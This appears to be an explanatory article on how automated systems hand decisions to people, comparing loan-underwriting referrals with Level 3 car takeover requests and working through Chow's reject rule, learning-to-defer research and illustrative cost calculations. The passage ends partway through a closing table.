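# Handing decisions from machines to people in lending and driving

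## What a handoff is, in a loan decision and in a car

A handoff is the transfer of a decision, or of control over a machine, from an automated system to a person. It begins with the event that triggers it and ends when the person is effectively in charge. Handoffs exist because designers build automated systems for a limited range of cases. A bank's software can settle many loan applications and some cars can drive themselves on some roads, but both will meet cases outside that range, and a person must then take over. Passing such a case to a person instead of deciding it is usually called deferral.

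Lending and driving are near opposite extremes in how much time a person has to respond to a handoff. An underwriter, the employee who decides whether an applicant gets a loan, may have hours or days for a case that the software passes on, while a driver may have only seconds to take over as the car keeps moving.

### A loan application that the score does not settle

Lenders sort applicants by credit score, a number that represents the estimated risk that a borrower will not repay. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024) explains how lenders calculate a simple score. It is a chapter, with text from March 2007, in the examiners' manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises banks in the United States. The lender uses a list of points, called a scorecard, to give points for facts on the application form, such as income, length of employment, time at the current address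 and whether the applicant rents or owns. The lender then adds up the points. In an invented example, an applicant gets 80 points for her income, 70 for eight years with one employer, 45 for four years at one address and 20 for renting, for a score of 215.

The lender also sets a cut-off, the score at which it starts to grant credit. A single cut-off produces two outcomes, accept and refuse. Some banks instead use a band of scores, and a person reviews every application that falls inside it. If the band runs from 200 to 230, the software sends the applicant with 215 points to an underwriter instead of accepting or refusing her. Lenders call this kind of deferral a referral. The right width for the band depends on how much a bad loan, a lost good customer and an underwriter's time each cost the lender.

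Applications can reach a person in other ways. A bank may apply rules in addition to the score, as the FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024) describes, so that a past bankruptcy counts separately from the points. Or it may use two scores, one from the application form and one from a credit bureau (a company that collects people's borrowing records). Applicants who pass both cut-offs get credit and those who fail both do not, which leaves a grey area of applicants who pass only one.

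A score inside the band can be a good estimate of a middling risk, rather than a sign that the model is unsure. The score only ranks people. To turn it into a probability of default, the lender has to calibrate it against the outcomes of its own borrowers. The FDIC gives the example of a score at which a bureau's chart predicts one bad account in 20 while the bank sees five in 20. A lender that drew its band from that chart would accept people it meant to refer.

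German banks use a version of this process with traffic-light ratings. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), describes the steps, drawing on interviews with people who work with such systems. A customer applies at the front desk, where an employee helps fill in the form. A credit bureau supplies a score, and the bank's own model combines it with other data to estimate the risk of default. Green means approval, red means rejection, and yellow means the application goes to a risk analyst, who does the underwriter's job.

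Suppose the applicant's income has dropped because she is on parental leave. The model registers the drop, but the analyst can take into account that it is temporary, or that she owns property that could secure the loan. The application waits until the analyst decides, and the software does not override that decision. This process does not require advanced AI. According to HIIG, most of the systems in use follow fixed if-then rules.

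### A car near the end of its operating domain

The car in the other case has a Level 3 system. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International, defines the levels from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At Levels 1 and 2, a human drives and the car helps with steering, speed or both. At Level 3, the system does all of the driving but needs a person ready to respond when it issues a request to intervene. A Level 4 system doesn't need that person, because it can always bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition (a stable state such as a safe stop) by itself. "A Level 3 car" is shorthand, because the level applies to the feature that is switched on. The same car may have no automation running once it leaves the motorway.

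Levels 3 and 4 both have an operating domain, the set of conditions that engineers designed the system for and showed it can handle. Only Level 5 has no such limits. An operating domain might be motorways with clear lane markings in fair weather.

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs one family of these systems, which keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians or cyclists and with a barrier between opposing traffic. For example, such a car might be travelling at 100 km/h while the driver watches a film on the central display. The sensors detect roadworks ahead, beyond which the lane markings disappear. The system must then issue a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand and SAE International calls a request to intervene.

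The film stops because the regulation requires the car to suspend such displays at once. A warning light comes on with a sound, a vibration or both. The car keeps driving and may slow down, but it must not stop unless the situation requires it. Within four seconds, the warning must become stronger and include something the driver can feel. The driver looks up and takes hold of the steering wheel. Once the car has also confirmed that the driver is attentive, for instance by using a camera to check that the driver is looking at the road ahead, the system switches off and the driver takes over.

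If the driver does nothing, the car begins a stopping manoeuvre, at the earliest ten seconds after the request started. It switches on the hazard lights and brakes, with a target deceleration of no more than 4 m/s². At a steady 100 km/h, the car covers about 278 metres in those ten seconds. Braking at the full 4 m/s² takes another seven seconds and 97 metres, so the car stops about 375 metres after the request began. When the end of the domain is known beforehand, as with a motorway exit, the regulation requires the request to start early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver doesn't respond. At this speed, that means at least 375 metres ahead. For roadworks that aren't on any map, the request starts when the sensors detect them, which is not guaranteed to be that early.

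The time budget is the time from the takeover request to the moment when the system can no longer cope. Takeover time is the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate control action, either turning the wheel or pressing the brake, which can happen well before the driver has the car under stable control. Definitions vary, and Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf, in *Considering human/machine interactions*, measure the time budget from the onset of the event to the impending crash.

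This car is still Level 3, even though it can stop automatically. SAE International allows a Level 3 system to reach a minimal risk condition in some circumstances, such as when there is a clear hard shoulder beside the lane, but requires a Level 4 system to do so whenever necessary.

### The parts of a handoff

Both stories break down into the same seven parts.

| Part | Loan application | Level 3 car |
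|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Score inside the band, or a rule | Approaching end of the operating domain, or a fault |
| Notice | New case in the analyst's queue | Light plus sound or vibration, stronger after 4 seconds at the latest |
| Receiver | Employee of the lender | Person in the driver's seat |
| Information passed | Application, score, financial data | Instruction to take over; the rest is visible through the windscreen |
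| System's behaviour while waiting | None; the application is on hold | Continued driving, then a stop |
| Acceptance | Analyst takes up the file | Hands on the wheel and attention on the road |
| Return of control | None for this case; the software handles the next one | New activation by the driver, if conditions allow |

The trigger for a handoff is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. In one of SAE International's examples, a car that needs visible lane lines reaches a stretch where they have faded. It continues for a while using its map and the vehicle in front, and the lines come back. When they fade again, for longer, it issues a request. So the operating domain has no sharp boundary, and somebody has to program how much fading is too much. In a bank, an employee can start the handoff. René Stephan, a customer adviser whom HIIG interviewed, assumed that his bank could not offer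 a mortgage to parents on leave until a colleague told him to have the application processed manually.

A car can also issue a takeover request because of the driver. Under the United Nations regulation, it must do so when the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must also detect at least two signs within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If it doesn't, it starts a warning, which becomes a takeover request after at most 15 seconds. This handoff is unusual because the reason for it is doubt about whether the driver is available, so the request also works as a test. A driver who was only sitting very still will respond, but if the driver is asleep and the alarm doesn't wake them, the car stops.

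A person may have to take over without any notice. SAE International expects the user of a Level 3 car to feel the car pull to one side when a front tyre bursts and to step in, whether or not the car issues a request. It does not expect the user to notice that the glass has fallen out of a side mirror.

The two cases differ most in how precisely they establish that a person has accepted the handoff. The regulation requires evidence of attention as well as a hand on the wheel, and the manufacturer has to show the approval body that the car can recognise a driver who is fit to take over. Engineers gather this kind of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. A bank can record that an analyst opened a file, but it is much harder to record whether the analyst thought about it.

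To hand control back to the machine in a car, the driver has to switch the system on again. It will start only if the road, the weather and the driver's state all meet its requirements. After a stopping manoeuvre, the driver must first restart the car.

### Supervision, override and appeal

People often use "human in the loop" for several arrangements that have little in common with a handoff. One is continuous supervision, the driver's job at Levels 1 and 2. The driver watches the road and the system the whole time and corrects the system when needed. There is no moment of transfer because the driver never gave the task away. The UN has separate rules for such driver control assistance systems, which the text on EUR-Lex places at Level 2. By contrast, an automated lane keeping system has primary control and performs the driving task instead of the driver, according to *Automated Lane Keeping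 Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency.

The user of a Level 3 system must be receptive, which SAE International explains by comparison with a fire alarm that people notice when it rings, though they were not monitoring it beforehand. The distinction between receptivity and monitoring is easy to lose while driving, and Bloomfield and colleagues use the term mode confusion for drivers who treat a Level 2 feature as if it were Level 3. The level scheme itself may contribute to the problem. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) call it today's prevalent taxonomy but find a gap between the clarity it offers and what its audiences understand. They also say that a clearly better taxonomy is hard to propose.

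An override occurs when a person, on their own initiative, replaces a decision or action that the system has already produced. A driver who turns the wheel firmly while the car is steering overrides it. In a car, the difference between an override and a handoff is small, because under the United Nations regulation, pressing the brake or accelerator firmly enough also triggers a takeover request.

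In lending the terms overlap more awkwardly, because the FDIC's definition of an override includes cases that software referred to a person. The FDIC calls it a low-side override when a bank approves someone who fails the system's criteria, and a high-side override when it declines someone the system would have approved. Under the definitions used here, an analyst who approves a red application overrides the software, but one who approves a yellow application does not, because the software had not decided. The FDIC regards a high volume of overrides as equivalent to having no cut-off, so a bank that counts approved referrals as overrides will look much less disciplined than one that leaves them out.

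An appeal comes after the decision, from the person it affects, as when a refused applicant asks the bank to look again. Lenders also run second reviews on their own initiative. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Overrides and Second Review Process* discusses these reviews together with overrides. Driving has no real counterpart to appeals or second reviews. A passenger can complain about a lane change only after the car has made it.

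### The person who takes over

The analyst who receives a referred application works for the lender and bears none of the applicant's risk. If the loan goes bad, the lender loses money and the borrower may lose a home. If the analyst wrongly refuses the application, the applicant doesn't get the loan. In a Level 3 car, the handoff goes to the user, whose own life is at stake, along with the lives of the passengers and everyone else nearby on the road.

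A lender can also pass the case back to the applicant, asking for payslips, a tax return or proof that a parental leave ends in March, and decide when the papers arrive. The car can't get more information from anyone else, and it has no time to wait. A driverless Level 4 vehicle is more like the bank, because it can stop and wait for remote assistance, which is advice from a person somewhere else. In an example from SAE International, such a vehicle stops before an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed. The assistant makes only that one judgement, and the vehicle does its own steering and braking throughout.

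Two ideas from research on people and machines describe what can go wrong in a handoff, whoever receives it. The first is situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A driver who has been watching a film has little of it when the request to take over comes, and must build it up while the car is moving. The analyst also starts with none, but the loan file does not change while she reads it.

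Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or the lack of it, instead of checking for oneself. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a driver who misses an obstacle they would have seen in an ordinary car, because the system gave no alert. For the analyst, the risk comes from the output itself. She sees a score of 215 before reading any of the application, and may then read the application as an explanation of the score.

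## Rules for deciding when a machine should defer

In the scorecard example, the lender sent every application with a score between 200 and 230 to an underwriter. Decision theory has had a rule for setting such limits since the 1950s. The rule is short, but applying it requires the probability of each outcome, the loss from each mistake and an estimate of how often the reviewer is wrong.

### Chow's rule

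The rule for deferring comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Worn print and electrical noise can make a character ambiguous, so Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, let the machine reject a character instead of naming it. Chow assigned a loss to each kind of error, to rejections and to correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss.

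For each case, the machine calculates the expected loss of every decision it could make. If the smallest of these losses is larger than the loss from deferring, it defers. Otherwise, it makes the decision with the smallest expected loss.

Suppose every error carries a loss of 1 and every deferral a loss of c. The best automatic decision is to choose the most likely answer, and its expected loss is the probability that this answer is wrong. The machine therefore defers when the most likely answer has a probability below 1 − c. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) gives Chow's rule in this form. With only two possible answers, the machine defers when the probability of either one lies between c and 1 − c, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out. If c is 0.2, the machine defers between 20% and 80%. If c is 0.5 or more, it never defers,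 because the more likely of two answers is wrong at most half the time.

Loans need the general version, because the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Suppose that approving a loan that goes bad costs the lender 5,000, refusing a good customer costs 500 in lost profit, and a review costs 40. If p is the probability of default, the expected losses are:

- Approve: 5,000p
- Refuse: 500(1 − p)
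- Refer to a reviewer who is always right: 40

Without a reviewer, the lender should approve an applicant when the expected loss from approving, 5,000p, is less than the expected loss from refusing, 500(1 − p). This is true when the default probability p is below 1/11, or about 9.1%. With the perfect reviewer, who costs 40 per case, referral beats approval when p is above 0.8% (5,000p > 40) and beats refusal when p is below 92% (500(1 − p) > 40). At this price, the lender should refer everyone except applicants whose outcome is almost certain.

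### Coverage and error

A lender may not know what a review costs, or may not want to put a price on a wrong refusal. Selective classification uses two rates instead of these prices. Coverage is the proportion of cases the machine decides itself, and the selective error rate is the proportion of those decisions that are wrong.

In an invented example, a model decides 1,000 loan applications and is wrong on 2% of the 600 easiest, 10% of the next 300 and 35% of the hardest 100. It makes 12 + 30 + 35 = 77 errors, a rate of 7.7%. Referring the hardest 100 to a person cuts coverage, the share of applications the model decides, to 90% and leaves 42 errors in 900 decisions, or 4.7%. Referring the next 300 as well lowers the model's error rate to 2% but cuts coverage to 60%.

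*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers plot this trade-off as a curve of accuracy on accepted cases against the share rejected. A lender can choose its point on the curve in several ways. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) compares Chow's model, which needs an explicit penalty for rejection, with two that don't. The bounded-improvement model maximises coverage, the share of cases accepted, while keeping the error rate within a set limit. The bounded-abstention model minimises the error rate while keeping coverage at or above a set minimum, which suits a lender with a fixed number of underwriters. In 1957, Chow had already considered minimising errors at a given rejection rate.

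Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), derives a general relation between the error rate and the reject rate, the share of cases sent to a person. A case exactly at the threshold has a chance of error equal to the threshold. If lowering the threshold from 20% to 19% sends another 1% of all cases to a person, the machine's errors fall by about 0.2% of all cases. Adding up such steps gives the error rate without checking any answers, provided the probabilities are right.

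These curves leave out what happens to the referred cases. A bank with a 2% error rate on its 600 automatic decisions may have a much higher rate on the 400 cases it referred to its analysts.

### A reviewer who makes mistakes

Now suppose that the reviewer in the loan example errs in 15% of cases, by approving 15% of the applicants who would default and refusing 15% of those who would repay. (The rate is invented, not a measurement of real underwriters.) A referral costs the 40 for the review plus 15% of the loss from each possible mistake:

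40 + 0.15 × [5,000p + 500(1 − p)] = 115 + 675p

Referral beats approval when

5,000p > 115 + 675p, so p > 115 / 4,325 = 2.7%

and it beats refusal when

500 − 500p > 115 + 675p, so p < 385 / 1,175 = 32.8%.

The band has shrunk from 0.8–92% to 2.7–32.8%, mostly because its upper limit fell. The reviewer will approve some applicants who are likely to default, and at 5,000 each, those approvals cost more than the lender gains from the good customers the reviewer saves.

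| Default probability | Approve | Refuse | Refer | Saving from referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 490 | 128.5 | −28.5 |
| 4% | 200 | 480 | 142 | 58 |
| 8% | 400 | 460 | 169 | 231 |
| 12% | 600 | 440 | 196 | 244 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 400 | 250 | 150 |
| 32% | 1,600 | 340 | 331 | 9 |
| 40% | 2,000 | 300 | 385 | −85 |

The last column compares referral with the cheaper of the two automatic decisions. The saving is largest at 9.1%, where approval and refusal cost the same. If a reviewer errs in more than about 46% of cases, a review isn't worth its cost of 40 even at that point, and the lender should refer nobody.

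The band also depends on whose losses count. The 500 is the lender's lost profit and leaves out what a wrong refusal costs the applicant. If that cost is another 500, the band rises to 4.3–50.6%, and the lender should refer many people whom it would otherwise refuse automatically.

### Learning to defer

A human reviewer's error rate varies across applications. For example, an analyst might read the accounts of self-employed applicants well but misjudge recent immigrants. Madras and colleagues (2018) introduced learning to defer, which trains a system on the person's record as well as its own so that the system can estimate which of them is more likely to be right about each case. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) credit that work with showing that accounting for the person's strengths and biases can improve accuracy and fairness over a fixed rejection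 rule.

The system has a classifier, which produces an answer, and a rejector r, which is 0 when the classifier decides and 1 when the case goes to the person. Let M be 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let H be the same for the human. Training seeks the classifier and rejector with the lowest average of

(1 − r) × M + r × H.

The best possible rejector defers when the person is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's most likely answer. If the classifier is 60% sure of a case and the person would be right 55% of the time, the classifier keeps it. Chow's rule with c = 0.2 would have deferred that case, because it doesn't account for how hard the case is for the person. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives a version with a fee for each consultation, so the person's probability of being right must exceed the classifier's by at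 least the fee. To apply this to loans, the lender would replace the ones and zeros with 5,000 and 500.

Developers can't train a system on this objective directly. Training normally changes a model's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss. But the deferral loss only counts errors. Most small steps change no decisions, so the count stays the same and doesn't show which direction would reduce it. When a decision does flip, the count jumps. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) describe direct minimisation as intractable for most kinds of model. Developers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function used in place of the deferral loss.

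In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag proposed an influential surrogate loss, described by Mou and colleagues, that treats "defer" as one more possible answer. A loan model would divide 100% among "repays", "defaults" and "defer". For each past case, the loss is the negative logarithm of the share given to the true outcome. If the person was right about that case, the loss also includes the negative logarithm of the share given to "defer".

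Suppose that 70% of a certain type of applicant repay, 30% default, and the reviewer is right about 85% of them. The average loss is lowest when the model's shares for "repay", "default" and "defer" are proportional to 0.70, 0.30 and 0.85, which gives 38%, 16% and 46%. "Defer" has the largest share, so the model refers these applicants to the reviewer. If the reviewer were right only 60% of the time, the shares would be 44%, 19% and 38%, and the model would decide. Both results match the ideal rule, because the reviewer's accuracy is above 70% in the first case and below it in the second.

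This match is guaranteed only if the model can represent any pattern, which a scorecard can't. According to Mao and colleagues, later work showed that the 2020 surrogate lacks a further guarantee, called realisable consistency. Under this guarantee, if a limited family of models contains one whose decisions are never penalised, minimising the surrogate should find such a model. Newer surrogates have both guarantees for a single expert, and Mao and colleagues extend them to several experts.

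Even a perfectly trained rejector can only choose between the machine's answer and the person's. In an example from Pugnana and colleagues, two yes-or-no facts together determine which of four classes a case belongs to. The machine receives only one fact, such as a pattern in a patient's vital signs, and the doctor learns only the other, from talking to the patient. Each is right half the time, and no way of dividing the cases between them does better. A model that receives both facts is always right. Pugnana and colleagues therefore propose that the system should sometimes ask the person for information and then decide itself.

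In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) study systems that choose both an expert and what extra information to buy for that expert. An extra source is worth buying if it reduces the expected loss by more than its fee. In the loan example, suppose an income check costs 40 and reduces the reviewer's error rate from 15% to 10%. The saving is 0.05 × (500 + 4,500p), which exceeds 40 only when the default probability p is above 6.7%. The lender should therefore buy the check only for referred applicants above that threshold.

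### More cases than reviewers

The rule so far applies when a reviewer is available for every case worth referring. When there are too few reviewers, Pugnana and colleagues prove that the system should rank cases by how much a reviewer's input is expected to reduce the loss, and refer them from the top until review capacity runs out. In the table, applicants at 12% and 8% come first, then those at 20%, 4% and 32%. The applicant at 40% is closest to an even chance of default, so a lender that referred the most uncertain applications first would start with the only case in the table that it should refuse without a review.

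If the lender has time only for referrals that save at least 100, the band narrows to between 5.0% and 24.3%, as it would if the price of a review rose from 40 to 140. The extra 100 is the value of the other case the underwriter could have reviewed in that time.

Reviewers also need slack, because applications don't arrive evenly. The simplest model in queueing theory has one reviewer, arrivals at random moments and review times that vary around an average (technically, an exponential distribution). If u is utilisation, the share of the reviewer's time that is taken up, the average wait before a review starts is

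u / (1 − u) × the average review time.

For an underwriter who needs 30 minutes per case on average and works eight hours a day, the waits are:

| Referrals per day | Utilisation | Average wait, in working hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 12.8 | 80% | 2 |
| 14.4 | 90% | 4.5 |
| 15.2 | 95% | 9.5 |
| 15.84 | 99% | 49.5 |

Raising referrals from 14.4 to 15.2 a day more than doubles the wait, to over a working day. At 16 or more, the queue grows without limit. If two underwriters share one queue at 90% utilisation, the average wait falls to about two hours, but it still rises steeply as utilisation approaches 100%.

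The wait changes which cases the machine should refer. If each hour costs the lender 10 because some applicants go elsewhere, a wait of 4.5 hours raises the cost of a referral from 40 to 85, and the right band becomes 3.7–28.9%. A narrower band produces fewer referrals, which shortens the queue and lowers the cost of each referral, so the lender has to set the band and staffing together.

The model also assumes that applications arrive independently, which isn't true when many cases become difficult for the same reason. A factory closure can make hundreds of local applicants hard to score, just as a blackout in San Francisco left many robotaxis needing remote assistance at once. The driver of a Level 3 car has no queue but must still take over within the time budget.

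### Reviewers who tire or expect a pattern

People's accuracy varies over time, but most work on learning to defer treats a person's chance of being right about a given case as fixed. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. In a set of image-labelling records, they also found nine people whose accuracy dropped by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session, although all nine had passed the attention checks.

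Their method lets the rejector consider the time and the person's recent record, so it sends fewer cases to someone who is doing badly. They tested it mainly on simulated experts. In the first experiment, a simulated person labelled sequences of 50 small photographs, with an accuracy that rose and fell like that of one of three real annotators. Counting both the machine's and the person's answers, standard learning to defer got 90.4%, 91.5% and 93.9% of the images right, and the new method got 93.7%, 93.7% and 94.8%.

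Mou and colleagues then replayed 200 real answers from each annotator. The gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last was too small to distinguish from chance. Because the answers had been recorded earlier, the test can't show how someone would react to a different selection of images.

The other two experiments had no real answers to replay, so they used simulated ones. For chest X-rays, the simulated radiologist followed a fatigue pattern from a published study, which Mou and colleagues exaggerated to make the methods easier to tell apart. The system's score for separating images with and without a condition rose from 0.792 to about 0.837, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For hate speech, the patterns of fatigue and practice were invented, and accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.4 points.

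Most of the gain on the photographs came from learning how the person's accuracy usually changed over a sequence of 50 images. The method lost at most 0.36 points without feedback on whether the person had been right. That is encouraging for lenders, who may wait years to find out whether an approval was a mistake. But the result holds only while the person's accuracy follows the pattern from training. The system also gets data on the person's accuracy only from cases it defers, so if it stops deferring to a tired analyst, it may not detect when she has recovered. Employers could also use records of each analyst's accuracy to monitor staff, a risk that Mou and colleagues raise.

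*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) covers experts who change over time and may come and go. The algorithm learns case by case, receiving feedback only on whether the chosen answer was right, not on what the others would have said, so it occasionally picks at random to learn about the alternatives. The main result is a proof that, under certain assumptions, the average gap between the algorithm and the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate.

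A deferral rule can change how well people perform by changing which cases they see. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) showed that three deferral methods refer rare classes disproportionately. In a set of chest X-rays, 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. With a target of deferring 10% of all images, the methods deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung.

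They then ran an experiment with 226 real people, recruited online and without special expertise. Each person classified 150 images of galaxies as smooth or non-smooth. The images came from those that a deferral method had passed to humans. One group saw equal numbers of both types, another saw 90% smooth galaxies, and a third saw 90% non-smooth. Participants were not told whether their answers were right.

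People did worse on whichever class they saw most. Accuracy on smooth galaxies was 62% in the group that saw mostly smooth ones, 72% in the balanced group and 79% in the group that saw few. Average accuracy was about 65% in both unbalanced groups and 75% in the balanced one, but the overall effect of group was not statistically significant once the analysis accounted for galaxy type. The interaction between group and galaxy type was significant.

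This is the opposite of what happens in airport screening, where people tend to miss rare items. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers. In the unbalanced groups, people who changed their answer after a longer run were more likely to be wrong. That analysis was exploratory, and loan analysts may differ from the participants, who were sorting galaxies. Still, every applicant in the 2.7–32.8% band is more likely to repay than to default, so an analyst reviewing referrals will see mostly good customers. If the effect carries over to lending, the analyst will refuse too many of them.

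### Where the rules fail

All of these rules rely on an estimated probability, which can be wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for each class. In the FDIC's example, a credit bureau's chart understated the risk by a factor of five. With an error of that size, an applicant whose real default probability is 10% is rated at 2%, just below the band. The lender approves her at an expected loss of 500, whereas a referral would have cost 182.5.

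*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that the rule depends only on which side of each limit a case is on, so not every error in a probability matters. If the limit is 80%, the decision is the same whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. Calibration matters most near the limits, where a lender can check it against outcomes, at least for the loans it approves.

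An unfamiliar case is harder to detect, because the model can give it a confident score. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where similar cases have different outcomes, from novelty, where the training data contained nothing similar. The applicant on parental leave is an ambiguous case if the model can't tell a temporary drop in income from a permanent one. More training data of the same kind won't help the model tell them apart, but an analyst who knows about the leave can.

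Chow's rule is poorly suited to detecting novelty because it relies only on the model's predicted probabilities. Logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, learns how the outcome depends on the applicant's data, but not which kinds of applicant are common. If someone types a yearly income into a field for monthly income, the model extends the trend it has learned and may produce a default probability close to zero. The application then falls far outside the referral band, and the lender approves it. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that models of this type can't support novelty rejection on their own.

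One remedy is a separate filter that compares each application with the training data before the model scores it. Such a filter works with any model, but it doesn't account for where that model makes mistakes. To catch both kinds of case, a lender needs one test for applications that score in the middle of the scale and another for applications unlike any in the training data.

Lending has a further problem that better modelling can't remove. The lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan. Defaults will reveal the mistake if the model underestimates a group's risk, but if it overestimates the risk, the lender refuses the whole group and gets no evidence to correct the estimate. Suppose the model estimates a 40% default probability for people in a new line of work when the real figure is 5%. The estimate is above the band for human review, so no analyst sees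 their applications either.

The same gap hides the reviewer's mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 referred applicants would default. A reviewer with a 15% error rate approves 15 of them and 765 of the 900 good applicants, so 1.9% of the loans default. A harsher reviewer who wrongly refuses 40% of the good applicants approves 540 of them and the same 15 bad ones. The default rate is then 2.7%, which looks only slightly worse. The lender can see that the second reviewer approves fewer people, but not that 360 of the refusals were mistakes, so it can't work out the 15% error rate that the calculation depends on.

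Learning to defer requires the true outcome of each training case, which a lender doesn't have for refused loans. Even the limited feedback in the work by Dang and colleagues is more than a lender gets, because it shows whether each automatic decision was right. To learn some of the missing outcomes, a lender could approve a few randomly chosen applicants whom it would normally refuse. If the model's estimate of 40% for an applicant is right, approving the loan has an expected loss of 2,000, compared with 300 for refusing it, so each test costs 1,700. A second opinion from an analyst costs only 40, but it provides only another judgement unless the analyst approves the loan and the lender can observe the outcome.

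## Why the same rule gives different answers in lending and driving

Chow's rule assumes a fixed penalty for deferring a case. That assumption roughly holds for a loan application, which stays the same until an underwriter reads it. But a car can crash before the driver takes over, and the driver may never respond.

Research on overloaded reviewers has already added a penalty for waiting. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, model a social network where a harmful post does damage in every period it stays online. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model that can pass questions to human experts. They penalize each expert review, each wrong automatic answer and each time step a question spends in the queue.

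Saketos and colleagues' best rule is to defer to an expert when the expected loss from the model's own answer exceeds the loss from one more deferral, including the delay it causes to later questions. They assume that the experts are always right and that questions can wait until an expert is free, but a driver can make a mistake, respond late, or both.

### The expected harm of a handoff

A fuller formula adds up what can go wrong from the trigger to the person's first decisions:

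C + W + q × F + (1 − q) × e × L

- C is the cost of the handoff itself, such as the analyst's pay.
- W is the expected harm while the system waits.
- q is the probability that the person isn't ready when the time budget runs out.
- F is the expected loss if that happens and the system has to manage alone.
- e is the probability that a person who is ready in time makes a serious mistake just after taking over.
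- L is the loss from that mistake.

The system should hand over if this total is smaller than the expected harm of every action it could take itself, such as carrying on or stopping. If waiting is harmless and the person is always ready and always right, the total is just C, and the rule becomes Chow's rule. For a loan, the two possible mistakes have different losses, so e × L becomes the sum of each mistake's probability times its loss.

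### A driver with ten seconds

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. Most drivers respond fairly close to the median time, but a few take much longer. The share who miss a time budget B is the part of a standard bell curve that lies above

ln(B / median) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the logarithms. With a median of 3 seconds, an s of 0.5 and a budget of 10 seconds, this comes to 2.41, and 0.8% of the curve lies above that point. The table compares these drivers with a slower group, who might have been absorbed in a film.

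| Time budget | Faster group (median 3 s, s = 0.5) | Slower group (median 6 s, s = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 s | 4.5% miss it | 40% miss it |
| 10 s | 0.8% | 20% |
| 20 s | under 0.01% | 2.2% |

The car would have to make the request about 25 seconds ahead to cut the slower group's misses to 0.8%. At 100 km/h, that is 700 metres before the roadworks.

Now suppose cars make 10,000 such requests with a budget of 10 seconds. One car crashes while waiting for the driver. If the driver doesn't take over in time, the car stops in its lane, and 5% of these stops lead to a crash. Drivers who take over in time crash in 0.5% of cases in the faster group and 2% in the slower group, who have had less time to look around.

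| Source of crashes, per 10,000 requests | Faster group | Slower group |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting (W) | 1 | 1 |
| Driver not ready (q × F) | 4 | 100 |
| Mistake after taking over ((1 − q) × e × L) | 50 | 160 |
| Total | 55 | 261 |

If the car would crash 200 times in 10,000 when driving itself through the roadworks, it should hand over to the faster drivers but not to the slower ones. Stopping in the lane every time would cause 500 crashes, which is worse than either. The dispute over whether carmakers should skip Level 3 depends partly on which group real drivers resemble.

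The automatic stop matters most for the slower group. Without it, if half of the missed requests ended in a crash, the crash totals would be 91 and 1,161. For the faster group, most crashes come from mistakes after taking over, because a driver can respond well within the time allowed and still not know what is in the next lane.

### A loan review that takes two days

In the earlier loan example, referring an applicant with an 8% probability of default had an expected loss of 169, compared with 400 for approving her automatically.

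If she waits two working days and each of those 16 hours costs the lender 10, the total rises to 329, which is still less than 400. Referral stops being worthwhile only after about 23 working hours, or nearly three days.

The chance of missing the deadline hardly matters here. If review times have a median of two days, with the same s of 0.5 as for the faster drivers, and the applicant needs an answer within ten days, the lender misses the deadline in 0.06% of cases. The loss from a missed deadline is about the same as from a refusal, which is 460 for this applicant, so it adds 0.3 to the expected loss. A failed loan review leaves the applicant about as badly off as a refusal, which is an everyday event, whereas a failed handover to a driver may leave the car stationary on a motorway.

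### Six conditions for a good handoff

Each term in the formula corresponds to something to check before relying on a handoff. The scores below are judgements about a typical referral and a typical takeover request.

| Condition | Terms | Lending | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person has enough time | q, e | Good: hours or days | Poor: seconds |
| The system can wait safely | W, F | Good: the application is on hold | Mixed: the car can stop, but perhaps in a live lane |
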